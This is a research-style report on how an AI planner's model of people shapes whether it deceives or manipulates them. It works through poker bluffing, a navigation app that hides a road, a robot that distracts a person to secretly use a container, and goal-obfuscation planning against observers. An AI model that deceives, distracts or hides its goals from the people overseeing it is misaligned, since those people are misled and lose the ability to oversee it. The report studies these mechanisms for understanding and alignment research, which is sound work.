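# How an AI planner's model of people affects whether it manipulates them

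## What is a human model, and when is influence manipulation?

A planner is a system that chooses its actions by predicting their consequences. The software that steers a self-driving car is one, and so is a poker program. Some of those consequences depend on what people do. A merge succeeds only if the driver behind brakes, and a bluff works only if the other player folds. The planner therefore needs an assumption about how people choose what to do, which is called its human model. Game theorists call it an opponent model, even when the other party is on the planner's side. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys the many ways of building such models, which may predict another agent's actions, goals or beliefs.

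A planner's model of people affects its honesty because the best action depends on how the model predicts they will react. If the model predicts that a driver will believe whatever appears on a screen, a misleading screen may score well, but it gains nothing if the model predicts that the driver will check. A planner can therefore deceive people without anyone programming it to. Research in game theory, robotics and language models bears on which assumptions about people make misleading them the highest-scoring plan.

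### People as part of the planner's world

The mechanism fits on one line. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, write the usual method as

$$\mathbf{a}_R^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{a}_R} \; R_R\big(s^0, \mathbf{a}_R, g(s^0, \mathbf{a}_R)\big)$$

Here $s^0$ is the starting situation, $\mathbf{a}_R$ is a sequence of robot actions, and $R_R$ is the total reward the robot collects. The function $g$ is the human model, which takes the robot's plan and returns the actions the person will take in response. The robot considers candidate plans, uses $g$ to predict the person's reaction to each, and chooses the one with the highest total reward. In the running example, an autonomous car earns more reward when a speeding driver slows down. Its model predicts that the driver will brake if the car pulls in front and accelerate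 otherwise, so the car pulls in front. The car influences the driver without being explicitly programmed to, because the reward it maximises depends on the driver's reaction.

In practice, researchers often do this by treating the person as part of the environment. Carroll, Shah and colleagues did so in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. They recorded people playing together, trained a model to imitate them, and put that model in the simulated kitchen. Its moves became part of the game's dynamics, like the 20 timesteps that soup takes to cook. A learning algorithm then trained the AI cook as though it were alone in that world. This cook did much better with a simulated human partner than cooks trained only with other AI cooks, and somewhat better with real people.

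A person's beliefs can enter the planner's calculation in the same way as another cook's moves, though they are harder to see. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) consider a person who does not know a robot's objective and learns about it by watching the robot. They describe the robot's situation by a triple $(x, \theta_h, b)$, where $x$ is the physical state, $\theta_h$ is what the person cares about, and $b$ is the person's current belief about the robot's objective. Every robot action changes both $x$ and $b$, and the planner chooses both changes only for the reward they lead to. It gives no weight to the accuracy of $b$ itself, so it will make $b$ less accurate whenever that leads to more reward.

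A planner whose human model maps screens directly to clicks, without representing the person's beliefs, would still favour misleading screens if those are the ones people click. This can happen whenever the predicted behaviour depends on the planner's actions and the reward depends on that behaviour.

### The formulas

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to what it does. A best response is the policy that scores highest against one particular prediction of the other party's policy. Writing $\hat\pi^H$ for the predicted human policy, the planner's best response is

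$$\pi^A \in \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,\hat\pi^H}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_A(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^A)\Big]$$

where $R_A$ is the planner's reward at each step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that come later. *BRExIt* (2022), a paper on opponent modelling in game-playing programs, attaches a condition to this definition: the other party's policy has to be stationary, which means that it does not change while the planner optimises against it. People often break that condition. In driving experiments by Sagheb and colleagues, participants yielded to a pushy autonomous car at first and did so less as the encounters went on.

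The formula is general, and the human models differ in what they put in the place of $\hat\pi^H$. A worst-case human always picks the reply that is worst for the planner. For a single move that gives the minimax plan,

$$a^A = \arg\max_{a} \; \min_{h} \; R_A(s, a, h)$$

in which the planner rates each of its actions $a$ by the most damaging human reply $h$ and takes the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a small game tree. The planner takes the branch on which it cannot get less than 3. The opponent then blunders, and the planner gets 7. Against an opponent, mistakes in the model are on the safe side.

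A noisy-rational human, also called Boltzmann-rational, usually picks the better option but not always. The probability of an option rises exponentially with its value to the person:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a')\big)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of option $a$ in situation $s$, and $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. As *Human irrationality* (2021) explains, a person with $\beta = 0$ chooses uniformly at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, the person approaches perfect choice. If one of two options is worth one point more than the other, the person chooses it half the time at $\beta = 0$, about 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$, and about 95% of the time at $\beta = 3$. The choice probabilities depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the value, so doubling every value has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. Interpreting a given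 $\beta$ therefore requires knowing the units of the reward.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives this formula by assuming only that a person's choices are good enough, in the sense that their average reward falls short of the best possible by some amount $\varepsilon$. Many probability distributions fit that description. The Boltzmann distribution is the one with maximum entropy, meaning that it builds in no further assumptions, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ corresponds to a larger $\beta$. This is a reasonable argument for using the formula as a default, but a weaker one for using it to model people, because we usually know more about them than their average shortfall. The formula makes the best option the most likely one for any $\beta$ above zero, so it cannot represent a person who reliably prefers the worse option because of how someone framed it. *Human irrationality*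 also models people who grab immediate reward or weigh losses too heavily, and those errors push choices in a consistent direction. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues for richer models of limited rationality on similar grounds, because without them an AI system will misread what people value from what they do. This matters for manipulation because a planner can exploit a bias on purpose only if its human model contains that bias.

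The cooperative partner comes from assistance games. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a human and a robot play a game with identical payoffs. The reward $R(s, a^H, a^A; \theta)$ depends on parameters $\theta$ that only the human observes, while the robot starts with a probability distribution over them. An optimal pair of policies maximises the common total:

$$(\pi^H, \pi^A) \in \arg\max_{\hat\pi^H,\,\hat\pi^A} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^A; \theta)\Big]$$

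The human and the assistant both gain if the assistant learns $\theta$, so the human has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn, although neither aim appears in the formula. Solving for both policies together assumes that the human plays their part perfectly. One can also keep the shared reward, fix a less perfect human policy, and compute only the assistant's best response to it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies both problems and finds that they give different answers about when an assistant should hide things.

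### Goals, competence and suspicion

"Adversary" and "partner" describe what a person wants, while "noisy-rational" describes how well the person gets it, whatever it is. The noisy-rational human therefore doesn't belong between the worst-case human and the cooperative partner on a scale from hostile to friendly. An opponent can make errors, as most poker players do, and so can a partner.

The two properties also interact. Carroll and colleagues compare the tree in which the opponent's blunder raised the planner's score from 3 to 7 with a second tree, in which both players receive the same payoff. In the second tree, the planner heads for the branch worth 8, expecting its partner to make the move that secures it, but the partner errs and both get 1, the lowest payoff available. The same kind of human error helps the planner in the first game and hurts it in the second, so whether modelling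 people as error-prone encourages manipulation depends on whose reward the errors reduce.

A third property is suspicion, or whether the person asks why the planner did what it did. Losey and Sadigh compare a rational human with a trusting one who has the same goals and optimises just as well. The only difference is that the trusting human learns from the robot's actions without considering that the robot may have picked them for their effect on the learner. The issue also arises in friendly settings. Emmons and colleagues describe a person who reads 37 degrees on a thermometer and concludes that it is 37 degrees, although an assistant might have been using the reading to send a message about something else.

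Any complete human model assumes something about all three properties, often without its designers noticing. The minimax formula above is an extreme case, because it assumes a human who is hostile, never errs, and responds to the planner's actual move. This human has no belief about that move that the planner could distort. In the noisy-rational formula, the human's suspicion depends on how one computes $Q$. If the $Q$ values depend on a belief that the planner can shift, and the modeled person never allows for the planner's influence, that person is gullible, however high $\beta$ is.

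### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Sagheb and colleagues define a robot as influencing a person if, compared with some baseline, its new policy earns it more reward and the person behaves differently in response. The definition is deliberately neutral, so it includes a car that flashes its lights to stop a pedestrian from stepping into the road.

Other authors classify influence by how it works, but they define the terms differently. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) defines persuasion as supplying information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its own reasoning, and treats deception and coercion as separate categories. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) use persuasion for any attempt to change a belief or behaviour. They divide it into rational persuasion, which offers reasons the target can examine, and manipulation,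 which bypasses the target's capacity to reason. Coercion is neither, because it reduces the target's options but leaves their judgement intact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, and adds that researchers disagree about how to distinguish it from legitimate influence.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the most careful account of what the disagreement is about. It offers four criteria that could be combined in different ways to define manipulation.

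Incentive is the criterion closest to what the planner computes. A system has an incentive to change something about a person if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. In a causal diagram, this appears as a path from the system's actions, through the person's state, to the system's reward. The incentive is stronger when the system has more power over people or a longer horizon. For example, no recommender system can addict a user in one step, but it might over many steps. A system with such an incentive may still lack the data or capacity to act on it.

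Intent is meant to close that gap. Carroll and colleagues ascribe intent to a system when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The point is to separate systematic patterns from accidents, such as a misleading action that a half-trained system happens to try once. Intent is fairly easy to check in a planner with an explicit human model, since one can look at what the planner computed, but it is hard to check in a language model, for which there is no agreed test.

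Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. In this account, influence is persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully assents, and coercion if they know but do not assent. It is unclear what the person must be aware of, since a user may know that a recommender exists without knowing what it maximises. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns against tying the two too tightly, because the proxy backfires in some cases.

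Harm is the most difficult criterion to apply. One proposal compares how the person fares with how they would have fared without the action, but this requires choosing a baseline. For a recommender, the baseline could be random content, a competitor's product or no platform at all. Akbulut and colleagues avoid part of the problem by distinguishing process harm, which lies in the attempt to get around someone's judgement whether or not it works, from outcome harm, which is what happens to the person afterwards. Their experiments with 10,101 participants support this distinction, because how often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed their minds. By contrast, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act focuses on outcomes, banning manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

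### Deception, with and without beliefs

Carroll and Akbulut both treat deception as the kind of manipulation that works through false beliefs. Researchers also disagree about what counts as causing a false belief.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The definition applies when users regularly form false beliefs that promote some other outcome of the system's training, such as winning a game or pleasing the user, whether or not the system has beliefs or goals. This makes it easy to apply but very broad. It covers poker bluffs, sycophancy, and language models that repeat common misconceptions because their training text contained them. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) finds the definition useful for classifying risks but too coarse to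 explain why a model behaved as it did. That objection matters here because the question is whether the planner's model of people caused its behavior.

In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni and colleagues published a causal definition of deception that does depend on why the agent acts. As restated in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023), an agent S deceives a target T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T has a false belief in the proposition, and S does not believe it. Belief and intention each have a behavioural test. An agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed it to be true and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. An agent intends an outcome if it would have been content with a different policy had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. *Ethical Implications of Training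 Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) points out that under this definition an agent can deceive by omission or with true statements, while honest errors and bugs do not count as deception.

Sahbane and colleagues work through a small war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees this and decides whether to attack, which T wants to do only if S is weak. S earns 2 for not being attacked and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. In equilibrium, S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S earns 2 by defending, whereas retreating would bring on an attack and earn it only 1. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would retreat and earn 3, so it bluffs to prevent the attack, which meets the intent test. T holds back just as it would if it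 saw that S was strong, so by the behavioural test T falsely believes that S is strong.

It is odd that the definition counts T as deceived one time in ten. T knows the rules and knows that S always defends, so T would correctly put the chance that S is strong at 90%. Emmons and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in a related case. They study observation interference, in which an assistant gives a person less information than an otherwise equivalent action would have given. They decline to call it deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, which are more uncertain but not wrong.

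### A navigation app that hides a road

Suppose two roads lead to a town. The motorway takes 30 minutes and the coast road 40. A navigation app has both in its map, lists only the motorway, and would lose nothing by listing both. Its planner earns more reward for shorter journeys. Three drivers use it:

- A tourist, who assumes the list is complete and would have preferred the coast road.
- A commuter, who also assumes the list is complete but would have taken the motorway anyway.
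- An informed driver, who knows that the app lists only the fastest road and that about one trip in ten has a prettier one they would have taken. Today is such a trip.

| Does it count as... | Tourist | Commuter | Informed driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence (Sagheb and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deception (Park and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deception (Ward and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes |
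| Manipulation, all four criteria (Carroll and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| Observation interference (Emmons and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tourist is the easy case, but even there, whether the app did harm depends on what we compare it with. The tourist lost a view worth more than ten minutes that an app listing both roads would have offered, but they may still be better off than with no app.

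The two definitions of deception give different results for the commuter. In the ordinary sense, the commuter falsely believes that there is only one road, and would say so if asked. The app repeatedly produces this belief in drivers because it shortens journeys, which meets Park and colleagues' definition. But the commuter would take the same route even after learning of the coast road, so by Ward's test their behaviour shows no belief about it, and they have not been deceived. The harm criterion is not met either, because the commuter loses nothing. Akbulut and colleagues could still object to the attempt as a process harm.

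The pattern is reversed for the informed driver, who holds no false belief in the ordinary sense and knows how the app works, so the app's influence is not covert. Yet they drive as they would if they had seen that there was no coast road, and they would have turned off if they had seen one. T is in the same position in the war game, and the result under Ward's definition is the same. Observation interference is the only category that covers all three drivers, because it depends on what the app could have displayed without giving anything up, not on what anyone believed, wanted or lost. If the coast road had been missing from the map data, even this category would not apply, because the app could not have displayed a fuller list.

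This report uses "influence" in Sagheb and colleagues' neutral sense. It uses "deception" in Ward and colleagues' sense, because their test for intent is whether the planner made its choice because of the effect on the person. A bluff therefore counts as deception even against an opponent who knows the odds. Merely withholding information from someone who knows the withholding policy does not, and is called observation interference. This distinction is a little arbitrary, but it follows the usage of the researchers who study each case. "Manipulation" is a broader term for influence that the planner has an incentive to exert, selects for its effect, and exerts in a way the person does not see. The definition leaves out harm because a planner's objective and human model are enough to show whether misleading someone is its best response, but not whether that person ends up worse off. That depends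 on a baseline that neither of them supplies.

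## Does planning for a worst-case opponent lead to deception?

Planning for a worst-case opponent leads to deception when the planner has private information that the opponent needs in order to choose well. Without private information, planning this way discourages deception. In chess, for example, both players see the whole board, and a minimax program rates each move by assuming the opponent will make the strongest reply. A trap is a move that looks like a mistake and works only if the opponent tries to exploit it. Because the program assumes the opponent will avoid the trap, it doesn't rate the move any higher for the chance that it might work.

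Chess and two-player poker are both zero-sum games, in which one player wins whatever the other loses. Poker players also hold hidden cards, so the minimax calculation has to cover whole strategies and not just single moves. A strategy gives the probability of each action for every hand the player might hold. John von Neumann's minimax theorem, as Jeary and Turrini (2023) state it in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, says that

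$$\max_{\sigma_1} \min_{\sigma_2} u(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) = \min_{\sigma_2} \max_{\sigma_1} u(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the planner's strategy, $\sigma_2$ is the opponent's, and $u$ is the planner's average payoff. On the left, the planner commits to a strategy and the opponent replies to it. On the right, the opponent commits first. The two sides are equal, so the planner loses nothing if the opponent learns its strategy, provided that its cards stay hidden. Both sides equal the value of the game. In these games, a strategy that guarantees this value is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, meaning that it belongs to a pair from which neither player gains by departing alone.

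The formula takes the minimum over every strategy an opponent could play, so it does not depend on who the actual opponent is. The planner computes the same strategy for a champion and a beginner, even if it has a record of the beginner's mistakes. The worst-case opponent knows the planner's strategy but cannot see the planner's cards. It has to guess them from the planner's bets, which is enough to make bluffing worthwhile.

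### A game with one bet

The planner and its opponent each put 1 chip into the pot. The planner then draws a card that is equally likely to win or lose, and only the planner sees it. The planner can check or bet 1 more chip. If it checks, the card decides who takes the pot. If it bets, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding 1 chip, and then the card decides. The planner's share is what it collects, minus the extra chip if it bet.

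| Planner's share | Opponent folds | Opponent calls |
|---|---|---|
| Bets a winning card | 2 | 3 |
| Bets a losing card | 2 | −1 |

Checking brings 2 with a winning card and 0 with a losing one. Betting a winning card never brings less than 2, so the planner always bets it. What remains is how often to bet a losing card, which is a bluff. If the planner bluffs with a fraction $b$ of its losing cards and the opponent calls a fraction $c$ of bets, the planner's average share is

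$$V(b, c) = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 + c) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, b\,(2 - 3c)$$

The first term comes from winning cards and the second from losing ones.

If the opponent knows that the planner never bluffs, it folds to every bet, and the planner averages 1, which is its own chip back. If the planner always bluffs, the opponent calls every bet, and the planner again averages 1. Between these extremes, the opponent's best response depends on $b$, the number of bluffs for each winning bet. The opponent loses 1 chip by calling a winning card and gains 3 by calling a bluff (the two original chips and the planner's bet), so calling and folding are equally good when $3b = 1$, or $b = 1/3$. If the planner bluffs less than that, the opponent does best to fold every time, which leaves the planner with an average of $1 + b$. If it bluffs more, the opponent does best to call every time, which leaves the planner with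 $3/2 - b/2$. The planner's guaranteed average is therefore highest at $b = 1/3$, where both expressions equal 4/3.

Similar reasoning gives the opponent's calling rate, $c$. A bluff earns the planner $2(1-c) - c$ on average, which is zero when $c = 2/3$. If the opponent called less often, the planner would profit by bluffing with every losing card. In equilibrium, the planner bluffs with a third of its losing cards, the opponent calls two-thirds of bets, and the planner wins 4/3 on average.

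The bluffs themselves earn nothing, because at that calling rate the planner averages zero with a losing card whether it bets or not. The profit comes from the winning cards, which now earn 8/3 on average instead of 2. The opponent has to call often enough to keep bluffing from being profitable, and the planner has a winning card for most of those calls.

An opponent who knows the planner's strategy knows that three in four of its bets come from winning cards. As in the war game described earlier, a successful bluff is still deception as Ward and colleagues define it.

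### When the planner predicts a weakness

Now suppose the planner predicts what this particular opponent will do instead of assuming the worst. If it predicts that the opponent will fold half the time, its best response is to bluff with every losing card, because a bluff wins half a chip on average and checking wins nothing. If it predicts that the opponent will always call, its best response is never to bluff, because each bluff loses a chip.

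| Planner's strategy | Opponent folds half the time | Opponent always calls | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluff | 5/4 | 3/2 | 1 |
| Bluff with 1/3 of losing cards | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Always bluff | 3/2 | 1 | 1 |

The worst-case model produces a planner that falls between the most deceptive and the most honest. A planner will bluff at every opportunity if it expects the opponent to call less than two-thirds of the time, and won't bluff at all if it expects more calls than that.

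If the prediction is right, either best response earns 1/6 of a chip more than the equilibrium strategy. If the opponent changes habits, the planner's earnings can drop to 1 chip, which is 1/3 below the value of the game. A strategy's exploitability is the value of the game minus what the strategy earns in its worst case. It is 1/3 for both best responses and zero for the equilibrium strategy.

The losses can be much larger in real poker, as Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) found in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*. They observed seven programs playing two-player limit Texas hold'em, modelled each one from how often it took each action, and computed an approximate best response to each model. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, so a player who always folds loses 750. The response designed for a very weak program called A60 won 2,170 from it, while a near-equilibrium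 strategy won only 93. But the same response lost between 305 and 701 against every other program in the test. The six responses designed for other programs all lost even to A60.

Their remedy, the restricted Nash response, assumes the model is right only part of the time. The planner solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability $p$ and can otherwise play whatever hurts the planner most. Setting $p = 0$ gives the equilibrium strategy, and setting $p = 1$ gives the best response to the model. Johanson and colleagues proved that, for any $p$ above zero, no equally safe strategy does better against the model. When they chose $p$ so that exploitability was about 100, the response to A60 still won 582 from it and lost no more than 45 to any other program.

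In the betting game, this remedy makes the planner either play the equilibrium strategy or always bluff, depending on its confidence in the model, $p$. Suppose the model folds half the time. If the planner bluffs too much, the unrestricted part of the opponent calls every bet, so the overall calling rate is $p/2 + (1 - p)$. The planner always bluffs if that rate is below two-thirds, which happens only when $p$ is above two-thirds. Intermediate strategies are possible, but each extra unit the planner wins from this opponent adds two units to its exploitability. The tradeoff is better in bigger games. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) studied Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker. Against an opponent who strayed from equilibrium in many small ways, a restricted response with $p = 0.5$ captured 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of its exploitability.

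### Safe for whom?

A stricter standard, called safe opponent exploitation, requires the planner to earn at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. According to Jeary and Turrini, Ganzfried and Sandholm first conjectured that no exploiting strategy could meet this standard, then disproved the conjecture in 2015. Their method relies on gifts, which are mistakes that lower the opponent's payoff even against an equilibrium strategy. The planner keeps a running total of these gifts and risks an exploitable strategy only when the total covers the possible loss. In the betting game, the opponent cannot give a gift, because a planner that bluffs a third of the time averages 4/3 at every calling rate. A planner held to this standard would therefore never change its bluffing rate, however badly the opponent played.

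Li and Huang instead allow the planner a fixed budget of exploitability. Their program counts the opponent's actions and treats a habit as a weakness only when the evidence clearly separates it from equilibrium play. It then computes a restricted response and, before using it, calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against it. The program discards the response if that amount exceeds the budget. A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's winnings but can't push its expected loss past the budget. In Leduc hold'em, the program gained 6.2 times as much as a method that waited for enough evidence to switch strategies completely. A simple mixture of equilibrium and best-response play, based on the same estimates, exceeded the budget by a factor of more than 13.

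A budget like this also limits how much a planner will deceive a weak opponent. With a budget of 0.1 chips in the betting game, the planner could raise its bluffing rate against the half-folding opponent from 33% to about 53% and win an extra 0.05 chips per hand. But "safe" in this literature means safe for the planner. Exploitability measures what a clever opponent could take back, so the budget restrains a planner only to the extent that someone might retaliate. If the planner's designers were certain that the opponent would never adapt, they could set the budget high enough to let the planner bluff with every losing card.

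Opponents can also exploit a planner that looks for weaknesses. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* that existing methods are often vulnerable to deceptive adversaries as well as to modelling errors. In the betting game, an opponent could fold half the time while the stakes were low, wait for the planner to start bluffing with everything, then call every bet once the stakes rose.

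Exploiting a weakness doesn't have to involve deception. In *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* (Wang, Boularias and colleagues, 2011), a table-tennis robot learned where human players preferred to serve and used this to choose a forehand, backhand or middle stance before each serve. Predicting the serves helped it return more balls without changing what the players believed.

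A planner that models people's biases can also deceive them without having private information. In *Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias*, Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2019) consider a defender who distributes a limited resource, such as police patrol hours, across locations. The adversary is an opportunistic criminal who does not plan ahead and who judges rewards as prospect theory predicts. Prospect theory is a psychological account of how people misjudge gambles, partly by giving too much weight to small probabilities. In the paper's worked example, the adversary treats a 1% chance as nearly 6%. One action is worth 2.3 on average and another 2.5, but the adversary values them at about 2.07 and 1.86 and so leans towards the worse one. The defender arranges the resources so that the adversary expects more than they will get. This would not work on a worst-case opponent, who would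 calculate the averages correctly.

### Hiding a goal from enemies and showing it to friends

The planner's secret in the betting game is a card, but a robot's secret may be its goal. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) describes a planner that can either hide that goal or reveal it. An observer knows what the robot can do and which goals it might have, but not which one is real. The observer's sensors show only part of what happens. In a toy world of stacked blocks, they might show that the robot lifted one block off another, but not which block it lifted. The observer keeps track of every situation that fits the readings so far. The robot knows how the sensors work, so it can calculate what the observer would believe after any plan.

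The designers tell the planner whether the observer is an adversary or a partner. For an adversary, the planner searches for a plan that reaches the real goal while the observer still considers at least $k$ goals possible. For a partner, it searches for a plan that reaches the real goal and leaves the observer considering at most $j$ goals possible. Both searches use the same algorithm and differ only in when they stop and which steps they favour.

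Kulkarni and colleagues demonstrated both on a physical robot that added sugar to a cup while a person watched. The person did not know that an unlabelled container also held sugar, and the alternative goal was to add salt. When the robot had to hide the ingredient, it asked the person to stir, which distracted them, and then used the unlabelled container. When it had to reveal the ingredient, it asked the person to pass the labelled sugar and used that. Both plans had three steps and put sugar in the cup, so the hiding plan is a clear case of observation interference. It is also manipulation as defined earlier, because the robot chose its request to distract the person without their noticing.

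Hiding a goal often takes extra work. In one blocks problem, the ordinary plan took six moves. The plan that kept three goals possible made the same six moves and then six more, most of which picked up blocks and put them down again.

The guarantee of $k$ possible goals can fail if an adversary has a copy of the planner, because the adversary can run it once for each possible goal and see which run produces the observed readings. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, fix this by adding randomness. The robot picks a random group of $k$ goals that includes the real one, picks one of those at random, and plans as if that were its goal. It then carries out a different plan that reaches the real goal but produces the same readings. If the goals are independent, even an adversary with unlimited computing power has at most a $1/k$ chance of identifying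 the real one. Randomness has the same role in the betting game, because an opponent who could predict which losing cards the planner would bet on would call exactly those bets.

Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish this kind of obfuscation, which keeps several goals plausible, from deception, which makes a false goal look more likely than the real one. Both require the robot to know what the observer can see, but deception also requires a more specific model of how that observer draws conclusions. A worst-case observer has no faulty reasoning to exploit, so planning against one naturally leads to obfuscation. If the observer can see everything, any deception has to end as the robot nears its real destination.

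Sometimes a friend and an adversary are both watching the planner. In *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019) give the example of a truck that must deliver two packages. Each of two factories has two packages, so there are six possible pairs. The friend can tell from barcodes which factory a package came from, but the adversary can't. If the truck loads both packages from the same factory, the friend knows which pair it is delivering, while the adversary can't rule out any of the six.

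This works only because the friend's sensors show something that the adversary's do not. If both observers had the same sensors and background knowledge, any action that informed one would inform the other equally. Even with different sensors, the robot may have to be less clear to the friend to confuse the adversary. In tests on three standard planning problems, each with five possible goals, the friend typically ruled out only about one more goal than the adversary did.

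### Why the same assumption makes robots cautious

Engineers who want to stop a robot from hitting people often assume the worst about those people too, but the result is usually caution. In reachability analysis, they work out the situations from which a person could cause a collision whatever the robot did, and then design the robot to stay out of them. If $d(s_t)$ is the distance between robot and person at time $t$, the quantity to calculate is

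$$V(s_0) = \max_{\pi^R} \min_{\pi^H} \min_t \; d(s_t)$$

where $\pi^R$ and $\pi^H$ are the policies of the robot and the person. A starting situation $s_0$ is safe if $V(s_0)$ is above zero, because the robot can then avoid a collision even if the person does everything possible to cause one.

Suppose an autonomous car is following another car, and both are travelling at 20 metres per second. The autonomous car takes half a second to react and can slow by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 50 metres to stop. If the driver in front can slow by 8 metres per second every second, they could stop in 25 metres. The autonomous car must therefore stay at least 25 metres behind. If its designers assumed that the driver would never brake harder than the autonomous car can, 10 metres would be enough.

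The worst-case assumption makes the car keep a greater distance but gives it no reason to mislead the driver. The modelled driver brakes as hard as possible whatever the car does, so the car gains nothing by flashing its lights or pretending to change lanes. Robots that influence drivers use models in which the driver reacts to the robot's actions.

The planner in the betting game also plans for the opponent's most damaging strategy, but the opponent can't see the planner's card, which limits the damage they can do. They must call at the same rate whether the card wins or loses. If the card were face up, the opponent would fold to winning cards and call bluffs, so bluffing would always lose a chip and the planner would average 1 instead of 4/3. Reachability analysis usually assumes that the worst-case person knows the positions and speeds of everything involved, so the robot can't benefit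 from keeping them ignorant. If engineers instead modelled a hostile person with limited sight, the safest plan might well be for the robot to hide.

Deception also depends on which actions the planner has available. A bet can mislead because the planner can make it with either card. If the rules let the planner bet only with a winning card, it could not bluff, and its average would fall to 1. The kitchen robot could use the unlabelled container secretly only when the person was not paying attention, and it distracted them by asking for help with stirring. If the robot had been unable to make that request, it could not have carried out its plan. Braking and steering can mislead other drivers too, but a controller that plans only to keep its distance from a worst-case driver gets no benefit from using them that way.

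The goals also differ. A poker opponent gains what the planner loses, so the worst-case assumption describes what they want. Engineers use a hostile driver to stand in for everything they don't know about real drivers, not because they think drivers want to crash. This worst-case assumption is reasonable for avoiding collisions but can be far too pessimistic elsewhere. A car that applied it strictly when merging might wait a long time for a gap that no driver could close. When a model of the other party is available, *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) offers one way to be less pessimistic without trusting the model's predictions completely. It generalises restricted Nash responses to games that are not zero-sum.

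In the betting game, hiding the card hurts the planner if the opponent wants the planner's share to be as large as possible. If the opponent can't see the card, the pair does best when the planner always bets and the opponent always folds, which gives the planner 2 chips. If the opponent can see it, they call when the card wins and fold when it loses, and the planner averages 5/2. Hiding the card therefore lowers the planner's average by half a chip, whereas it raised the average by 1/3 of a chip when the opponent was playing against the planner.

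## Does a shared goal remove the reason to hide information?

A planner that shares a person's goal has no reason to exploit them, but it can still have reasons to hide things from them. It usually does better by being open, as it did in the betting game when the other player shared its goal. Hiding something may still be best if the planner has no better way to tell the person what it knows or to find out what they want.

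### Why exploiting a partner doesn't pay

A planner exploits someone when it earns reward by getting them to do something worse for them. In an assistance game this can't happen, because the person and the assistant receive the same reward. If a false belief leads the person to a choice worth 3 points less to them, the assistant loses 3 points too. Its reward also depends on what the person values, not on what they approve of, so it gains nothing by fooling them into approving. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to prefer assistance games to RLHF, in which a model can score well by misleading the people who rate it.

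*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* contrasts a shared goal with the principal–agent problem in economics. An employer has to design incentives because employees have desires of their own. A robot has only the objective its designers give it, so there would be no conflict if they could write down the correct reward. Since they can't, they make the person's reward the robot's objective and leave the robot to learn what that reward is.

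The person may accept a small loss to teach the robot what they want. In an example from the same paper, a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, and only the person knows $\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52. A person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the robot assumes the person is simply making what they like best, and started out considering every value of $\theta$ equally likely, it will estimate $\theta$ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot will conclude that they value the two about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on the supplies they make and gains 3.2 on the supplies the robot makes.

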